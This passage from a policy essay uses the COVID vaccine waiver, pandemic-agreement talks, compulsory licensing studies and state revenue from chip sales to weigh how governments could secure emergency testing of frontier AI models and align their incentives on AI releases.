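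### Whether patents or know-how limited supply

Opponents of the waiver mainly argued that poorer countries were short of vaccines because of scarce raw materials, too few suitable factories and too few people who knew the processes, rather than because of patents. Supporters replied that companies would not build factories or train people while they risked being sued, and that a government using compulsory licences would have to deal with many patents in many countries. Three cases help to separate these explanations, though none does so perfectly.

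AstraZeneca shared both the rights to the Oxford University vaccine and the process for making it. In June 2020 it agreed that the Serum Institute, already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, would produce a billion doses for low- and middle-income countries. India approved Serum's version in January 2021, and by the end of November Serum had made more than a billion doses. No other arrangement helped poorer countries as much so quickly. However, Serum had large factories before the pandemic, so the shared know-how does not fully explain this result.

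Even this success depended on the Indian government, which halted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had relied heavily on Serum. Serum resumed deliveries to the scheme only in November. By the end of the year, COVAX had allocated just over 800 million doses, against a goal of about 2 billion.

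In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its know-how. It shipped 807 million doses in 2021, while no other company appears to have brought a copy of its vaccine to market. Syam and Abbas report that Moderna persistently refused requests to transfer its technology, including from the WHO's Covid-19 Technology Access Pool. This looks like strong evidence that patents were not the main obstacle to other companies making the vaccine.

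It is an imperfect test, though. Moderna alone would decide when the pandemic was over for the purposes of its promise, which made it risky to build a factory that relied on it. In March 2022 Moderna made the promise permanent for 92 poorer countries, not including South Africa, and told companies elsewhere that it expected them to respect its patents. Other companies also held patents on parts of the technology, such as the tiny fat particles that carry the mRNA into cells, and Moderna could not waive those.

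The third case is the South African hub, which the WHO announced in June 2021 to teach mRNA vaccine production to poorer countries. By February 2022, Afrigen, a small company at the hub, had made laboratory batches of its version of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help. This was impressive progress for a small company in eight months, but much work remained before it had a product. When the WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023, the hub had not supplied any doses to the public.

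The cases suggest that shortages of know-how and factories limited the supply of vaccines more than patents did. Patents could still stop a willing manufacturer, such as the Canadian company Biolyse, which never got the licence it needed to make 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for Bolivia. Nobody found out whether Biolyse could have made the vaccine without Johnson & Johnson's help.

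### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the original waiver say it was never tried. Within days of the decision, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, complained in *TRIPS Waiver* (2022) that members had adopted it "belatedly" and called it insufficient. Syam and Abbas, in a paper the South Centre also published, describe the outcome as a "fragment" of what India and South Africa had requested. The decision left out trade secrets and came after the shortage, so it cannot show what a full waiver would have done in early 2021.

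The waiver's lack of use does not prove that the idea was bad. The full waiver would have removed some of the legal risk of building a factory. It would also have let a government stop protecting manufacturing secrets, for example by passing on the files that a vaccine company had submitted to its medicines regulator. The pressure of the talks may also have encouraged drug companies to offer voluntary licences for their antiviral pills in late 2021, although nobody has shown this.

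The proposed waiver would have released governments from a duty to protect trade secrets, but it would not have obliged Moderna to explain its process to anyone. The governments in Washington, Brussels and Berlin could most easily have ordered Moderna, Pfizer or BioNTech to do that, but none of them wanted to. When the US government's bargaining power was greatest, it committed about $10 billion to Moderna's vaccine without requiring the company to share the technology. A full waiver in early 2021 would probably have helped some manufacturers a year or two later but done little about that year's vaccine shortage.

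Because of the delay, Syam and Abbas want the WTO to decide faster on waivers. They also advise developing countries to make better use of the exceptions already in TRIPS, such as the one for security, without waiting for everyone else to agree.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to settle these questions before the next pandemic by adopting the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it requires very little of members on know-how. Article 11 requires them to promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". A company in Moderna's position could therefore refuse again. The United States, where Moderna and Pfizer are based, has left the WHO.

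The agreement is more demanding about products. During a pandemic, manufacturers that take part in its system for sharing pathogens are to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, with at least half of that share free. In return, the companies would get rapid access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens from the countries that find them.

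Members left the details of this exchange to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. They have been negotiating the annex since July 2025 and missed their first deadline in May 2026. In September almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the talks called for binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

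The African countries have the most developed alternative. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their "federated model", in which samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer that wants access must sign one agreement with that country or region and a second with the WHO about what it will give back. Some negotiators object that companies can often find a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding a sequence is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster "when they can see what comes back".

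Negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) have been slow even without an emergency. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that members spent part of the September round discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Delegates told him their positions were converging and they saw no reason to rush. The next round ended on 13 November without a finished text, and members now aim to have one ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The WTO's vaccine decision expires a month later unless WTO members extend it.

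### Agreeing terms before an AI emergency

An AI emergency would probably leave less time than the pandemic did. If criminals began using a new model to break into hospital networks in dozens of countries, governments there would want to know within days what the model could do and which systems to repair first. A procedure like the WTO's would be too slow to help. The American export directive of June 2026 took effect almost at once because the government relied on existing rules and did not need anyone else's agreement.

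What happens when members fail to agree matters as much as the deadline for agreeing. The WTO can't act on a proposal until every member accepts it, so a company's home state can protect the company by waiting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Governments that wanted emergency tests of frontier models would do better to copy the convention's rule and agree in advance on which events would trigger a test.

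They should also avoid Moderna's kind of promise. A developer could announce that it would not sue anyone for examining its model in an emergency, and outsiders would be no closer to examining it. Testers would need the developer's engineers to give them a working connection, switch off the safeguards, explain odd results and say which internal tests had already failed. An emergency agreement would have to name those duties:

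- how many hours the developer has to open access, and at which site
- which foreign testers it has already vetted
- which staff must be available to help them
- who sees the findings, and how soon

The developer's home state would also have to sign the agreement. India's export halt cut off buyers who had a contract with a willing supplier, and an American export order could similarly block a foreign tester whom a developer had invited. The agreement would therefore need a standing American authorisation for the vetted testers, which officials could issue much more easily before an attack than during one.

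The talks on pathogens show that such terms are hard to get even when nobody is in a hurry. African countries at least have pathogen sequences that vaccine companies need. A country without a frontier developer has less to offer, but it can provide evidence of misuse. Kenya's banks, for instance, could share detailed records of attacks in which criminals used a model, which would help the developer improve its safeguards. In exchange, Kenya could ask for a place among the vetted testers, or at least for their findings. The developer might answer that it could get similar records from other customers, much as drug companies can find sequences elsewhere. It would find it harder to turn down a group of countries offering prompt and complete records under one contract.

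A deal on testing AI models should still be easier to reach than the vaccine deal, because it would not help rivals make the owner's product. It could also start with two or three developers and a handful of governments, without waiting for global agreement.

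## How exclusive rights and licensing income change incentives

Abbott's retaliation against Thailand showed that an owner may withhold a drug it has already developed. Drug companies also warn that they will develop fewer new drugs if governments weaken their rights. An AI developer could make the same argument against an order to license its model, and could add that income from the model pays for its safety research. A government that earns more when its companies sell more AI may also judge the risks differently from one that earns nothing from AI.

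### German patents after the First World War

A week before the Armistice in November 1918, the US Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed German chemical patents to American companies at below-market rates.

In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) tested whether compulsory licensing of German patents made American chemists more or less inventive. They sorted nearly 130,000 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow categories and used difference-in-differences to compare the 336 categories in which Americans had licensed a German patent with the rest. Patenting by Americans rose by about 20% more in the licensed categories. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase, so a general boom in those branches of chemistry is unlikely to explain the result.

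The full effect appeared only in the early 1930s, partly because the patents left out so much know-how. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired both Bayer's patents and its production machinery, but could not work out how to make Bayer's 63 drugs, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors.

The effect on the German owners matters more for the argument about incentives. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied 79,591 German chemical patents filed from 1900 to 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each field where Americans had licensed their work than in other fields, an increase of 28%. The published version, *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (2017), gives the same figure.

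Some of the new patents may have been defensive filings of little value, so Baten and colleagues counted only patents whose owners paid the rising renewal fees for at least five years. They still found a 17% increase. The increase was largest in fields that had seen little competition, which suggests that the threat of American rivals pushed the owners to invent more. But in azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patenting fell from about 29 a year to 24.

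This is good evidence that losing some patents doesn't necessarily discourage an inventor, but it tests only part of the drug companies' argument. The Germans lost patents only once, in one foreign country, because of a war. They could still patent new inventions there afterwards, and by 1930 they were getting more US patents than before the war. By contrast, a permanent rule letting governments license any successful AI model would affect what investors expect from the next one.

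### The Bell System's free patents

In 1949, the US government sued the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents, including those on the transistor, for free to almost any applicant in the United States. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents.

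*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses citations to measure how much other companies built on Bell's inventions. It matches Bell's patents with others of the same year and technical class that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954, when news of the likely settlement began to spread. Over the next five years, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17%. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase.

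None of the increase in innovation came in telecommunications, the industry the government had wanted to open to competition. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a rival that could use Bell's patents for free had hardly anyone to sell to. The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found a lasting increase in innovation, again only outside telecommunications.

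Bell did less follow-on work on the licensed inventions, but other companies' gains outweighed the loss. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell cut back so little because it was a monopoly with a government-regulated rate of return. Frontier AI developers are not regulated monopolies, so they might cut back more.

### Drugs that lose protection during trials

The best evidence that weaker rights do harm comes from drugs still in development. Gaessler and Wagner, in *Patents, data exclusivity and the development of new drugs*, examined 1,769 drug candidates whose patents were at risk of cancellation during clinical trials. A company that loses its patent still has several years' protection for its trial data, but it can usually expect fewer years without competition.

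Simply comparing drugs that kept their patents with drugs that lost them could mislead, since companies may fight hardest for the patents on their most promising drugs. Gaessler and Wagner address this problem in their 2019 draft, *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*. When a rival challenges a patent at the European Patent Office, the examiner who granted it sometimes takes part in the decision, for reasons unconnected with the drug's prospects. Patents are more likely to survive when that examiner takes part, so Gaessler and Wagner could use the examiner's involvement to separate the effect of losing a patent from the quality of the drug.

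One study estimates that each lost year of exclusivity cuts the chance of completing a drug by about 16%, so a project with a 30% chance of success would fall to about 25%. An earlier draft of the study, which covered fewer drugs, gave a smaller estimate. The draft also found that companies usually dropped a drug soon after losing the patent, and that large companies with many other candidates reacted most. Some of the money presumably went into those other candidates, so the total loss of new medicines is probably smaller than 16%.

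The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offers a weaker test. It allows Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to negotiate the prices of some drugs. Pills and other small-molecule drugs become eligible seven years after approval, and biologics, which come from living cells, after eleven. Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic*, compared cancer trials for the two groups. All three work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body.

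Becaris Publishing reports the council's updated figures for company-funded trials of cancer drugs already on sale. New trials a month fell by 40.7% for small-molecule drugs and 36.3% for biologics. The law may have contributed to both falls, but so may something else, so the comparison can attribute only the difference between them, 3.4 trials a month, to small-molecule drugs' earlier negotiation date. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) adds that its earlier research found no similar fall in government-funded trials, which is some evidence that the law was responsible. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to lead to only about two fewer entirely new drugs over ten years, according to *The Inflation Reduction Act’s Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*.

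| Case | What the owners lost | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| German patents, American inventors | Control of their US patents | 20% more patents |
| German patents, German inventors | The same | 28% more patents |
| Bell System, 1956 | All royalties on existing patents | 17% more citations by other companies, none of the increase in telecoms |
| Drugs in trials | One year of exclusivity | 16% lower chance of completion |

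These results can be reconciled because the Germans and Bell had already paid for the inventions they had to license, while the drug companies still had expensive trials ahead and could save money by stopping. An order to license one finished AI model would resemble the Bell case. If developers expected the same order for every future model, they would be more like the drug companies and might spend less on the next training run.

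The historical licences all covered patents, which their owners had already published, so a developer forced to hand over secret weights could lose much more. This evidence gives a developer little reason to refuse an inspection on its own computers.

### Why the studies say little about safety

These studies count patents, citations, trials and completed drugs, but none measures spending on safety. A patent on a safer chemical process counts the same as one on a stronger explosive. If a company responded to forced licensing by inventing more and testing less, the data would show only an improvement.

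Budish, Roin and Williams's *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* is more relevant here because it examines which kinds of research companies choose. Trials of early cancer treatment and prevention take much longer than trials of treatments for late-stage cancer. They find that private companies invest too little in the longer projects, and suggest this is because companies are impatient and a patent's fixed term keeps running during the trials. Some AI safety research may have a similar problem, because its benefits come late and much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer, and stronger exclusive rights would not necessarily fix that.

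No published study appears to have measured how intellectual property rights affect an AI developer's spending on safety. Developers do not publish comparable figures on that spending. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 without publishing how much the team had used.

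In theory, exclusive rights could either help or harm safety. Bostrom notes that a leading developer has less room to slow down and test safeguards when competitors are close behind, so forced sharing could reduce safety by shrinking the leader's advantage. But a developer with secure rights might instead spend its extra income on a larger model. The German results give slight reason to worry about compulsory licensing. If it made the owners invent more because they feared competition, the same pressure could leave AI developers less time for testing.

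### Washington's share of chip sales

The US government already takes a share of the revenue from some AI chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get authorisation before selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant the authorisation. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%.

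The first deal had a doubtful legal basis because the US constitution bans taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law bans fees for export applications. In January 2026 the government imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips as another way to collect the money, exempting most chips intended for American use. Taiwan manufactures the chips, but those bound for China have to go through the United States for independent testing, so they incur the tariff.

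These payments are a tax on hardware, not licensing income from a model. But they create the same conflict of interest as a share in model sales would, because the government that decides whether a sale is safe also earns money when it approves the sale.

Critics can fairly say that a payment does not make a dangerous sale safer. A Chinese military laboratory able to use H200 chips against the United States could do so whether or not the US Treasury had received 25% of the price. The government also raised its percentage when it allowed the sale of a stronger chip, which looks like charging more for a larger risk.

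The timing does not quite fit the idea that Washington sold its approval. Officials decided to allow H20 sales to China before they agreed on the government's share of the revenue, and they said they wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The sums are also small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. If Nvidia sold $20 billion of H200s to China, the government's 25% share would be $5 billion, or less than 0.1% of federal spending. The wider benefits of a successful AI industry, such as jobs, tax revenue and military strength, probably influence American officials more than this revenue does.

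Defenders can add that the income came with controls. The January rules require the independent tests and cap the number of chips a company may sell to China at half the number it sells to American customers. A levy may also slightly reduce sales by raising the price.

### What happened with offshore oil

Offshore drilling provides a longer record of governments both earning money from a dangerous industry and regulating it. Until 2010, a single American agency, the Minerals Management Service, collected royalties from offshore oil and enforced the safety rules. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The government split up the agency, and the presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that the agency's pursuit of revenue had weakened its safety oversight.

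Norway depends far more on oil than the United States does. It taxes oil profits at 78% and owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest producer. Yet since 2004 it has had a separate safety regulator that does not collect oil revenue. A state that expects decades of oil income also has a good reason to prevent a disaster that might turn the public against the industry.

The comparison suggests that it matters which officials depend on the income. Outsiders would worry more about a safety institute whose budget rose with AI sales than about a treasury that collected the same money and left testing to another agency. But separating the two roles does not fully solve the problem, because a president or prime minister can still overrule the safety agency.

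### Public stakes in AI companies

Some governments have bought shares in AI companies or their suppliers. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants, most of which it had promised under an earlier programme, into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. The stake gives the government an interest in Intel's profits but very little additional control.

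State investors have also invested in model developers. Several Chinese city governments have backed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral, the leading French developer. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. China and France can regulate the developers their public investors have backed, while Abu Dhabi has a financial interest in American developers but cannot approve or forbid the release of their models.

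France shows how a home state may behave. In November 2023, during the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models that companies like Mistral build, preferring a code of conduct. The wish for a European competitor to the American companies explains this position better than the hope of dividends, because France's public bank had only a small stake in Mistral, and Germany and Italy took the same position without one.

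Some developers have suggested wider public ownership. In October 2025, Anthropic included national investment funds with stakes in AI among its ideas for responding to economic disruption. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. These proposals are mainly about spreading wealth, and neither would give a foreign overseer the right to test a model.

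Bostrom hopes that wide shareholding will give influential people a personal reason to oppose government seizure of AI companies. The same people might also oppose an expensive safety order, since a delayed release would lower the value of their shares. His partial answer is that powerful AI would affect shareholders in ways besides profit, so they might press a company to consider more than its income. For example, a Kenyan pension fund would not want a dividend from a model that helped criminals empty Kenyan banks. But shareholders will only act like this if they expect to suffer a fair amount of the harm themselves.

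### A model of income and harm

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model would earn $10 billion and cause expected harm of $15 billion. Expected harm is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The release would leave the world $5 billion worse off.

The developer's home state receives 25% of the income, through taxes and shares, and suffers 10% of the harm. It gains 2.5 from the total income of 10 and loses 1.5 from the total harm of 15. This leaves it with a net gain of 1, so it approves the release even though the total harm exceeds the total income. In general, a state approves a release when the income it receives exceeds the harm it suffers. With these shares, the home state would approve a release that earns 10 as long as the total harm stayed below 25.

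Suppose the state's share of the harm rises to 25%, the same as its share of the income. It gains 2.5 but loses 3.75, so it refuses. When the two shares are equal, a state comes out ahead only if the world as a whole does, so its choice matches the joint interest. The last column of the table covers a safer model that also earns 10 but causes expected harm of only 5.

| | Share of income | Share of harm | Result if harm is 15 | Result if harm is 5 |
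|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 100% | 100% | −5 | +5 |
| Home state | 25% | 10% | +1 | +2 |
| State with equal shares | 25% | 25% | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| State with little AI income | 2% | 10% | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The state with little AI income makes the opposite mistake. It correctly refuses the dangerous model but also refuses the safer one, which would benefit the world. Giving such countries a veto but none of the income could therefore block good releases. Paying them part of the income would correct this, and taking that money from the home state's share would also make the home state more careful. With only 10% of the income, the home state would gain 1 from the dangerous model and lose 1.5, so it would refuse it.

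This is the best economic argument for joint ownership, but it assumes, among other things, that countries know their shares of the harm in advance. Intelsat could base its members' quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic, but nobody can forecast with similar confidence which countries' hospitals an AI-assisted attack will hit, and the shares would change whenever a country improved its defences.

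The model also assumes that a government weighs all the gains and losses to its population. In practice, a finance ministry may receive the income this year while the harm falls on patients, bank customers or the next government. Matching the country's shares of income and harm would not correct the choice of a minister who counted only the revenue. Money is also a poor measure of some losses. No dividend compensates for a pandemic that kills millions, and if a catastrophe threatened every country's survival, each country's percentage of the harm would mean little.

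Competition causes a further problem. Suppose a state with 25% of both income and harm refuses the dangerous model, but a developer in another country releases an equally dangerous one the next month. The state still loses 3.75 and earns nothing, whereas approving its own model would have reduced the net loss to 1.25, assuming that two releases would do no more harm than one. If the state is sure that the other model will be released, it approves its own, even though its shares are equal. Equal shares therefore work only if the states that could release such a model act together, or if the refusal prevents the harm.

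Finally, the states have to agree on how large the harm is. If a developer estimated the harm at 5 when it was really 15, a state with equal shares that believed the estimate would expect to gain 1.25 and would approve the dangerous release in good faith. It would need its own tests, or tests by someone it trusted, to discover the mistake.
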